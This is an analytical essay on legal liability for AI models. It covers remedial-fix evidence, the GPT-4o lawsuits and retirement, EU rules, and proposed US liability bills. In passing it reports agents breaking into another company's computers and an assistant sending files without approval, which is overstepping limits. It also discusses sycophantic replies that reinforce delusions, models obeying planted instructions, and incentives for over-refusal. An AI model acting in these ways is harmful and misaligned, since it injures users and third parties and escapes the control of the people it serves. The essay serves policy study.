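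### How jurors react to a fix

In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao and Santos (2019) tested how learning of a later repair affects jurors' verdicts. More than 1,700 people recruited online each watched a trial video of about 15 to 17 minutes and gave a verdict. In one case, a tenant had fallen down a steep staircase, and in some versions the landlord later added a landing. In the other, a man had been injured on a snowboard, and in some versions the manufacturer later redesigned it.

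Claimants won more often in both cases when the jurors knew about the repair. But Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* reports that in the snowboard case average damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and the share of blame that jurors placed on the claimant rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.076 and p = 0.11), but the fall in net damages, after deducting the claimant's share of the blame, was significant (p = 0.04).

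Multiplying the averages gives net damages of about $214,000 without the evidence and $140,000 with it. On those rough figures, a claimant with a 40 per cent chance of winning would need the evidence to raise it to about 61 per cent to break even. When the researchers combined liability and damages, they found no significant difference in the value of a snowboard claim. They suspect that damages were lower because the redesign made the manufacturer seem less blameworthy. The staircase case showed no such effect, so the result may depend heavily on the facts.

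The experiments also tested two jury instructions, both reproduced in Holland & Hart's *Understand the Two-Edged Sword of Subsequent Remedial Measures*. The simple instruction told jurors that they "may not consider it as evidence that the product was defective", and it had no apparent effect in the snowboard case. The longer instruction explained that the law is meant to encourage repairs and that companies sometimes improve products that were not defective. It reduced findings of liability in the staircase case but did not eliminate the effect of the evidence, and its effect in the snowboard case was not significant.

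If A claims both strict liability and negligence in a California trial, the jury may consider the March fix for the first claim but must ignore it for the second, and an instruction alone may not make jurors do this. A company that fixed a dangerous flaw within weeks might prefer the jury to know about the fix. In the example, though, jurors would also learn about the January tests, which could make the March fix look late.

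### B: injured on the old version

B is in a stronger position than A because the company had known about the flaw for three months when he was injured, and a safer version already existed. The jury can hear about the fix in any of the three courts because it came before his injury. If A and B sued together in federal court, the jury would have to consider the fix in B's case and disregard it in A's, so the company might ask for separate trials.

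His claim depends on why he was still using the old version. If the company was running it on its own servers for its own customers, it has little excuse for not updating it after a few weeks. Some delay is reasonable, because releasing an update to a small group first helps catch mistakes. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed the risk of releasing a change to everyone at once. But a company that has confirmed a danger should at least add a temporary safeguard for people waiting for the update.

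In the example, a separate company built B's health app on the old version. Developers that sell access to their models often let deployers stay on a fixed version so that an update doesn't unexpectedly change how an app works. If the developer told the deployer in March exactly what was wrong and the deployer ignored the message, most of the blame belongs to the deployer. If the developer announced only "improved health responses", the deployer may not have known that the old version was dangerous.

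The developer could also have switched off the old version, which is the closest equivalent to a recall. American law is cautious about recalls because retrieving physical goods is expensive. Under section 11 of the 1998 *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or government order required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Michigan's Supreme Court refused to impose a general duty to recall or retrofit in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995). California is more favourable to claimants. In *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment* (1994), a case about a crane, an appeals court accepted that failing to run an adequate retrofit campaign could be negligent.

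The usual reasons for caution are weaker when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer does not have to track anyone down and is still supplying the dangerous version every day. B can therefore claim that the developer acted carelessly in April, rather than that it failed to carry out a recall. The developer's best answer is that a sudden shutdown would break many apps, including some that people depend on. That might justify a few weeks' notice, and it would be more convincing if the developer had sent a specific warning at the start.

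A model that people download and run on their own computers is much closer to an ordinary product, because the developer can't replace it remotely and may not know who has it. The developer can still publish a clear notice and offer a safer version. If B read that notice and kept using the old model, a court would probably reduce his damages for comparative fault or, in some states, reject his claim.

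### C: injured by what the fix left behind

C's assistant was one-fifth as likely as A's to approve of stopping medicine. That does not defeat C's claim, but he can't argue that the company ignored the problem, so he has to identify something more that it should have done.

The company knew that the new version would still fail in 8 per cent of these conversations, so it could foresee the kind of injury C suffered, but that alone does not make it careless. Suppose users have 100,000 such conversations a month, one bad reply in 400 leads to a serious injury, and the average loss per injury is $200,000. The old version caused 100 injuries a month and the new one causes 20, so the fix prevents $16 million a month in losses and leaves $4 million.

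Under Learned Hand's formula, a court would compare the cost of the *next* precaution with the losses it would prevent. If a prominent message telling users to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping their medicine cost $300,000 and saved $2 million a month by halving the remaining injuries, leaving it out would be careless, however much good the March fix had done. If the only remaining option was further retraining, and this made the assistant refuse so many sensible questions that it cost $5 million a month, the company would not be careless for declining it.

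A known failure rate becomes a serious legal risk when a company's records show that it rejected an inexpensive fix. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and could have made it safer at little cost. A company that records why it judged an 8 per cent failure rate acceptable, what else it tried and when it will test again is in a better position than one that stopped work when the rate fell.

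Regulators face the same question about software repairs in cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States to strengthen the warnings and checks in its Autopilot driving system. Most of the repairs were made through a remote software update. Four months later the federal road safety agency began investigating whether the fix was adequate, partly because updated cars had still crashed. The update did not end the inquiry, but it also did not prove that the cars were still defective.

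C may also be able to use the earlier injuries as evidence. *Ault* allowed evidence of two other gear box failures because experts had found the same physical weakness in all three parts. The company will object that A and B were using a different version. C can answer by showing that the retrained model gives the same kind of reply, only less often. If the company announced in March that it had solved the problem, C can also point out that its own tests showed otherwise.

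### The European rules

The EU's new product liability directive has no equivalent of Rule 407, but under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. A could therefore rely on the March fix together with the January tests, but not on the fix alone. The court must also consider any recall or other safety intervention by the company or an authority. Similarly, in English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not require a court to infer a defect merely because a later product is safer.

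B benefits most from the directive. Article 11 normally lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect results from something within the manufacturer's control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, even through another company. A developer that could have replaced the old model in B's app would struggle to argue that the defect was outside its control.

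Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer is not responsible for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The preamble also states that the directive does not itself create a duty to provide updates. A company may stop supporting an old product, but may be liable if the product then becomes unsafe while the company could still have updated it.

C can rely on the part of Article 11(2) that covers updates themselves, particularly if the retraining introduced a new danger. Suppose the March version was so cautious that it refused to tell a user what to do about a missed dose of insulin. The company could not defend itself by showing that the January version would have answered correctly. The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may restrict it. A company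 that had measured the 8 per cent failure rate could not use this defence for that flaw.

An update may also determine which directive applies. An assistant that went on sale before the new rules took effect generally stays under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification can make it a new product. Where no specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Adding the ability to send payments might qualify, but retraining that only makes the assistant safer probably would not.

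### OpenAI's later safeguards and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that it had introduced age prediction in most markets to estimate whether a user is under 18. ChatGPT for Teens followed in August. The Raines are suing in a California state court, so under *Ault* they may be able to use these changes to support a strict liability claim if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

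Some of the changes are stronger evidence than others. The *Ault* majority noted that an improvement made soon after an accident can show that the improvement was feasible when the accident happened. Parental controls arrived about five months after Adam's death, and other software had offered them for years, so OpenAI could hardly say they were impossible in April 2025. The teen version arrived 16 months after his death, so OpenAI can argue more plausibly that it needed the time. The Raines would also have to show that a particular safeguard would have helped Adam. Parental controls, for example, work only if a family sets them up.

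OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said that some users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Futurism reported at the time that nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on GPT-4o.

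Someone harmed by GPT-4o after its return in August 2025 would be in much the same position as B. OpenAI had already replaced the model and then brought it back, and Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of a withdrawal that came before the injury. OpenAI's comparison, published that October, found fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI could argue that adults asked for the older model and chose it knowingly. But many of them liked it for its warmth, which the lawsuits allege contributed to the harm.

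The final retirement is weaker evidence. In *In re Mentor* (2010), a federal judge excluded evidence that a company had decided to stop selling a medical device, regardless of why it did so. A California court might admit the retirement in a strict liability claim, but OpenAI attributed it to low use and improvements in newer models, and its announcement did not mention safety. A jury could doubt that explanation because of the lawsuits, but it would need evidence from inside the company to reject it.

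OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o would remain available through the API after its retirement from ChatGPT. Other companies could therefore keep offering it to their own users, who might not know which model they were talking to. The announcement gave no safety reason for the change, so it gave those companies no reason to reconsider offering the model.

Continued access through the API partly helps claimants who need to test the model. The version ChatGPT ran on a given day may differ from the one sold to developers, which also lacks ChatGPT's system prompt, memories and safety filters. Storing the weights is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the surrounding software working for years is harder, and an expert also needs suitable hardware to run the model.

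No reported ruling has yet settled how much of a withdrawn assistant a developer must preserve, but courts have issued broad orders to preserve assistants' output. In a New York copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep all ChatGPT outputs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June the district judge refused to reconsider the order. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes the courts' attitude as "preserve broadly first, negotiate smartly later".

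Preserving one model raises fewer privacy concerns than preserving millions of people's conversations, so a judge should find it easier to order the model's preservation. OpenAI can hardly say it did not expect to need GPT-4o as evidence. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

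### Does a fix end the case for an injunction?

Unlike damages, which compensate for past harm, an injunction controls what a company does next. A company that has already changed its behaviour will therefore argue that the court has nothing left to order. The Supreme Court considered this argument in *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1953). The government had sued to stop a man from sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned soon afterwards. The court held that his resignation did not end the case, because he remained free to return. But it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction, because the government had not shown a real danger that he would do it again.

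GPT-4o's return in August 2025 illustrates why a voluntary withdrawal may not satisfy a judge. A company can restore a hosted model quickly and may have commercial reasons to do so. GPT-4o's retirement in 2026 looks more lasting, since OpenAI said newer models now offered what its users had wanted. Even so, a claimant could ask for an order about the behaviour rather than the model, because a successor could be just as agreeable.

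Florida's case against OpenAI raises the same question on a much larger scale. After a federal judge returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), the state asked on 28 September 2026 for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and stop the assistant from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

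OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models the week before (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Florida cites OpenAI's public support for slowing down as a reason for an order, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". If OpenAI intends to pause anyway, an order would burden it little. OpenAI can reply that an order is then unnecessary, and that a company should be able to change its plans when the facts change.

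The pause is relevant to only part of the motion. It might persuade a judge that a ban on training is not urgent, though a company could end a voluntary pause at any time. It doesn't change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers today, so OpenAI would have to rely on age prediction and its teen version for that part, and show how well they work. No reported ruling has decided the motion.

A judge who wants to order a repair could name a test, the highest acceptable failure rate and the person who checks it. This would be more workable than ordering that the assistant must never encourage anyone to stop taking medicine, which would put the company in breach the first time the model failed. Even the March version fails in 8 out of 100 such conversations. The judge would have to choose the acceptable rate, though, and courts have so far mostly left that decision to the companies.

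## Would a different liability rule work better?

A company has to know its assistant's failure rate before it can decide whether to accept it, and the liability rule affects whether it finds out. If users' complaints suggest that an assistant reinforces paranoid beliefs, but the company has not measured how often this happens, the rule could give it a financial reason either to test the assistant or to avoid testing it.

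Negligence is the basic rule today. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed four alternatives, sometimes in combination: strict liability, a presumption that the product was defective, immunity for companies that publish what they know, and a fund that pays victims regardless of fault.

### Why a company might prefer not to test

In an example with invented numbers, the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the flaw is serious, in which case it would cause $20 million in injuries. A test costs $1 million and would reliably show whether the flaw is serious. A fix costs $6 million and would prevent $15 million of the injuries, leaving $5 million.

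Testing is worthwhile if one counts everybody's costs. Without a test, the expected loss is 30 per cent of $20 million, or $6 million. With a test, followed by a fix if the flaw is serious, the expected total is

$1m + 30% × ($6m + $5m) = $4.3m

Fixing the assistant without testing it first would cost $7.5 million on average, because the fix would usually be unnecessary.

The company, however, compares only its own costs. Suppose it is liable only for flaws it actually knew about. If it does not test, it pays nothing. If it tests and promptly fixes any serious flaw it finds, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining injuries. It therefore saves money by not testing, because the test and the possible fix cost $2.8 million on average.

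| Rule | Company's expected cost if it does not test | Expected cost if it tests and fixes | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, counting only what the company knew | $0 | $2.8m | Not testing |
| Negligence, with a duty to test that claimants can enforce | $6m | $2.8m | Testing |
| Strict liability | $6m | $4.3m | Testing |
| Presumption of defect | $10m | $2.8m | Testing |
| Immunity for disclosing known flaws | $0 | $2.8m | Not testing |
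| Compensation fund with a flat levy | The levy | The levy plus $2.8m | Not testing |

The $10 million under a presumption of defect includes $4 million in claims for similar injuries that had nothing to do with the flaw. A company without test results could not rebut those claims, but one that had tested its assistant and fixed any serious flaw could show that the design was reasonable.

These results assume that liability is the company's only reason to test. Real companies also test to keep customers and satisfy regulators, and because many of their staff care about safety. The example also assumes that the company can pay what it owes and that the test works. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, so a clean result may be wrong.

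The most important assumption is that everyone the flaw injures is fully compensated. Under strict liability, testing is the cheaper choice only if victims recover more than about 62 per cent of their losses. Under negligence with a duty to test, the threshold is about 47 per cent, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable for the $5 million in injuries that the fix does not prevent.

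Test records can also help claimants win. Suppose that, under strict liability, victims recover all their losses if the company has test results but only half if it does not. Not testing then costs the company $3 million and testing costs it $4.3 million, so strict liability also gives it a reason not to test. The claimant does not have to prove what the company knew, but must still prove a defect and causation, and the company's own measurements are often the best evidence of a defect.

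### Keeping negligence

American courts do not limit negligence to what a company knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker against asbestos manufacturers that had never tested how their products affected people in his trade. The court held that a manufacturer must test its product and have an expert's knowledge of it. But many courts do not treat a failure to test as a wrong by itself, so the claimant must still show what a proper test would have revealed. That may be impossible once an AI model is out of service.

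The best argument for keeping negligence is that it applies to any technology without a new statute. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. Lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop, the largest companies have the most influence over the rules, and agencies are slow to update them. Dickinson would let judges adapt general principles case by case and keep legal change "rare, modest, and general". The UK taskforce's statement on AI harms also relies on existing law.

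Much of the litigation so far supports Dickinson's view that existing rules can cover new situations. Judges have applied precedents about books, charts and ride-sharing apps to chatbots without waiting for a legislature. But the common law is not limited to negligence. American judges developed strict product liability themselves when they thought negligence law did too little for people injured by mass-produced goods, and they could extend it to AI assistants.

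Developing the law case by case is also slow, and a settlement can end a case before an appeals court states a rule, as happened in *Garcia*. A company deciding whether to pay for a test has to guess what a court will expect of it several years later.

Some members of Congress want to write a duty of care into federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to reduce major risks that companies already know about.

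A duty limited to known risks, rather than foreseeable ones, would reward the company in the example for not testing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. That power would weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because an official could ask for test results before anyone was hurt.

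### Strict liability and the AI LEAD Act

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The main weakness is that the harm that triggers liability must still be defined. If the law requires a defect, courts will still have to settle much of the old dispute over design. If it covers every injury a model causes, companies will pay even when no safer model was possible.

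The main federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill of September 2025 sponsored by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It treats every AI system as a product, so a claimant suing under it would not have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a service. It also clearly covers behavioural flaws, because it defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", the selection of training data, and fine-tuning.

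A claimant could sue a developer on four grounds:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in its instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" during foreseeable use or misuse.

Only the last of these is strict liability in the full sense. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design only for claims of careless design, and waives it if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". It does not define "defective condition", so a court would have to decide whether an assistant is defective if it has a tendency that no known training method can remove, such as obeying some planted instructions.

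For warnings, the bill still requires the claimant to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is better than requiring actual knowledge, because research on sycophancy is public, so a developer could not escape liability by declining to study its own model. But the test gives a developer some reason to avoid discovering a risk that nobody else has described.

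The bill favours deployers. If the developer is in the case and can pay, the court must release a deployer that asks to leave, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. In the earlier email assistant example, this could release the company that let the assistant send files without approval, because reading and sending email is a use the developer intended. The claimant could reply that the email assistant is a separate AI system and that the company counts as its developer because it designed the assistant, but the bill doesn't clearly resolve this.

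Senator Durbin, who introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Hawley, argues that letting victims sue will force companies to develop products "with safety in mind" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The sponsors' summary says that companies often prefer to get a product to market quickly (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). The advocacy groups Transparency Coalition and Fairplay support the bill.

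The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, which National Law Review says could raise fairness and due process concerns. Retroactive liability would serve to compensate people such as the families now suing OpenAI, since it cannot change how companies tested models they have already released. Companies could reasonably object that they priced and insured their products under different rules.

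The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

The Future of Life Institute has also written model bills for state legislatures. Its strict liability bill would allow class actions, ban forced arbitration, and void contracts that make someone else reimburse a frontier developer. It would give claimants six years to sue after discovering an injury. A second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would declare frontier models to be products and allow joint and several liability across the companies that supply and use them. Neither has legal force unless a state adopts it.

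### Unintended actions against third parties

The SAFE AI Act would impose liability for a narrower kind of harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the draft would directly address the affected company's claim.

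The draft would do much less for people harmed in conversation. A user who follows a flattering assistant's advice is not a third party. Suzanne Adams was a third party, but her son killed her, and it would be hard to call the killing an action of the model. The draft therefore covers agents that exceed their task much better than it covers sycophancy or false statements. A planted instruction is a harder case because the attacker intended the model to obey it, but the developer did not.

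Strict liability seems easiest to justify for harm to third parties. American law already applies it to blasting, where a neighbour can do little to avoid the danger and gets no benefit from the explosion. A company is in a similar position if an unknown AI agent deletes its database. The company did not choose the agent, agree to its terms or see its warnings. Courts can also recognise a break-in or a deletion more easily than they can decide how much a chatbot must agree with its users before it is defective.

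Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November 2026. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December the proposal was a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

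Other lawmakers have similar aims. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by the developers' agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

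### A presumption that the company can rebut

Hilbert, who proposed the five layers of responsibility, recommends in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

The best argument for this rule is that it makes test results valuable to the company. Under the other fault-based rules, a company's records mostly help the people suing it. Under a presumption, the company can defend itself with good records and loses if it has none. California already applies a version of this rule to design defects under *Barker*.

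The rule could also encourage companies to choose easy test conversations and measure only what they expect to pass, because they would need the results for their defence. Courts would have to examine how closely the tests resembled real use, especially the long conversations in which delusions tend to develop. Companies would also sometimes pay damages for reasonable designs because they could not prove the designs were reasonable.

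The EU's new product liability directive includes presumptions of defect and causation. The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Article 4 of that proposal would have required courts to presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced, if the claimant met three conditions:

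- The company had breached a legal duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The breach had probably influenced the system's output.
- The output had led to the damage.

This presumption was narrow. In a case about a user with paranoid beliefs, the court would have presumed only that the company's breach of duty, such as skipping a legally required test, explained the assistant's replies. The family would still have had to prove the breach itself and that the replies led to the injury, which is usually the hardest part of the case. For systems that the EU does not class as high-risk, including many general assistants, the presumption would have applied only if the judge found the link between the breach and the replies excessively difficult to prove.

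The proposal had a clear advantage over the directive that survived because it would have helped businesses as well as individuals and did not depend on a company having put a product on the market. A firm that suffered a break-in by an agent still in testing could have used it.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability legislation after recent incidents with agents, and questions about harm during testing. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, is among those discussing the gaps left by the withdrawal.

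### Immunity in return for disclosure

In June 2025, Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The protection would cover errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. Under the bill, if an assistant gave a doctor the wrong dose and the doctor prescribed it, the patient could normally sue only the doctor.

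The developer would have to publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the training data, the tests, the results and the product's limits. The other is a model specification, which includes the system prompt, any constitution used in training, and the instructions for people who rate the model's responses. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures.

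Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Its immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, and the bill would not affect suits by ChatGPT's ordinary users. Its best feature is the information it would release, such as the instructions given to raters. These could show whether a company had told raters to prefer agreeable answers, which would help outsiders predict sycophancy.

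The bill's weakness is its rule on updates. A developer that "discovers a new and material failure mode" has 30 days to update its documents. It loses immunity only if it misses that deadline and the omission then causes harm. The 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, so a company that suspects a problem can delay the deadline by not testing. The bill partly addresses this by requiring model cards at least as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry. But if no company tests for sycophancy, the required standard will be low.

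Adding a duty to test would lead companies to look for flaws, but not necessarily to fix them. The company in the example would spend $1 million on a test to gain immunity from $6 million in expected claims. Once it had published the result, though, liability would give it little reason to spend another $6 million on a fix. A court might call it reckless to ignore a very dangerous flaw that was cheap to fix, but recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness. The bill relies on the professional to notice the warning and catch the error.

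The Senate sent the RISE Act to its Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists no later stage. The bill had not become law by 1 December 2025, the date it was meant to take effect.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models without requiring a professional to check the output. A developer would avoid liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026, and it went to the state senate's Executive Committee that month. Its protection is harder to justify than the RISE Act's, because a report on the developer's website does not help a stranger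 harmed by the model.

### Funds for vaccines, reactors and polluted land

Congress created a compensation programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government shows another cause. Hilbert notes that about 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

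The best argument for a similar AI fund is that it could pay families without years of litigation over defects and causation. The levy on each user could be small. Hilbert puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, so 10 cents a year from each would raise $90 million, enough for 180 awards of $500,000.

Deciding who qualifies is difficult. A severe allergic reaction within hours of a vaccination is fairly distinctive, while depression and delusions are common among people who have never used a chatbot. A strict list of injuries would exclude many genuine victims, but a loose one would turn the fund into general insurance for mental illness. The fund might work better for measurable losses, such as data that an agent deletes without permission.

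A flat levy also gives companies no reason to test or fix anything. The levy could instead rise with each company's record of injuries, but then officials would have to decide which injuries each company caused. Vaccine makers received protection from most design claims as part of the bargain, and regulators review every vaccine before sale. Giving AI companies the same protection without a comparable review would remove a check on their designs without replacing it.

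Hilbert also suggests pooled insurance like that of American nuclear operators, who must all contribute if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's own insurance. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool might encourage AI developers to share test methods and report dangerous behaviours to each other. A careful developer could object that it would be subsidising a reckless one.

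Superfund, the American law on polluted land, imposes strict liability. The government can make past owners, operators and waste producers pay for a clean-up, and one company may owe the entire cost unless it can show that its share of the harm is separable. Hilbert suggests a similar rule for cases in which different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. The companies, rather than the victim, would have to work out who contributed what, and they would have nothing like barrels of waste to count. Hilbert presents pooled funds as a complement to fault-based liability, and none of the federal bills discussed above would create such a fund.

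### Refusals, open models and small firms

The objection about over-refusal is that a company pays for the harm its model's answers cause but receives only part of the value of the helpful ones. Suppose a million people ask a type of medical question, each answer is worth $2 to the user, and the answers lead to one injury that causes $500,000 in harm. The answers are worth giving, since their total benefit is $2 million. But if the company earns 20 cents per answer and must pay for the injury, it takes in $200,000 and pays out $500,000, so it will train the model to refuse.

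This objection is strong against liability for every injury but much weaker against a rule that requires a defect, because a court weighing risks against benefits would count the value of the answers to users and find the design reasonable. The AI LEAD Act would be less open to the objection if it also applied the alternative design requirement to strict liability, though claimants would then have more to prove. Liability for an agent's unauthorised break-in also raises less concern, since few users lose anything if the agent refuses to break in.

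Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, also object that they cannot monitor users, who may deliberately remove the safeguards. The AI LEAD Act exempts a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". But a modification counts only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and anyone who releases an open model anticipates changes. The exemption may therefore not protect the developers who need it most. A clearer rule would make the person who removed a safeguard responsible for the resulting harm, while leaving the developer liable for flaws in the original model.

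Strict liability would be expensive for small firms because a test costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million. A firm whose app could cause at most $500,000 in injuries should not have to spend $1 million on a test. The AI LEAD Act does not exempt small firms, and its definition of AI covers even simple prediction software. A small deployer could also become liable in place of a developer that has gone bankrupt. Rules like these could strengthen the largest companies, as Dickinson fears.

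Limiting the rule to frontier developers, as the Future of Life Institute's bills do, avoids much of that burden, but it also exempts a small company that adapts an old model into a companion app for teenagers. Such a company may have too little money for any liability rule to deter it, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that its victims received some compensation, and an insurer might require tests before offering cover.

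### Does liability duplicate regulation?

Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a safety regulation would make a product defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. A court could consider compliance as evidence for the company, but it would not be a complete defence. This seems reasonable for AI, because regulators will not have thought of every harmful behaviour. Companies can object that they should not have to satisfy a regulator and then defend the same decision before a jury. The case for a full defence would be stronger if a regulator had examined the specific flaw and approved the company's response.

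Regulation can also impose a test that the company cannot avoid, which most liability rules do not. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. They add that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Either measure could reveal a behaviour that a company suspected but had not measured, but only if the evaluators looked for it, and a review confined to cyberattacks and biological weapons would miss sycophancy.

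Once someone else has tested the model, the liability rule has less effect on whether the flaw is discovered, but it still affects whether the company fixes it. If the test in the example revealed a serious flaw, even a negligence rule based only on actual knowledge would lead the company to spend $6 million on the fix, because ignoring the result would expose it to $20 million in claims. Strict liability would lead to the same decision. Under immunity for disclosure or a flat levy, the company could publish the result without fixing the assistant.
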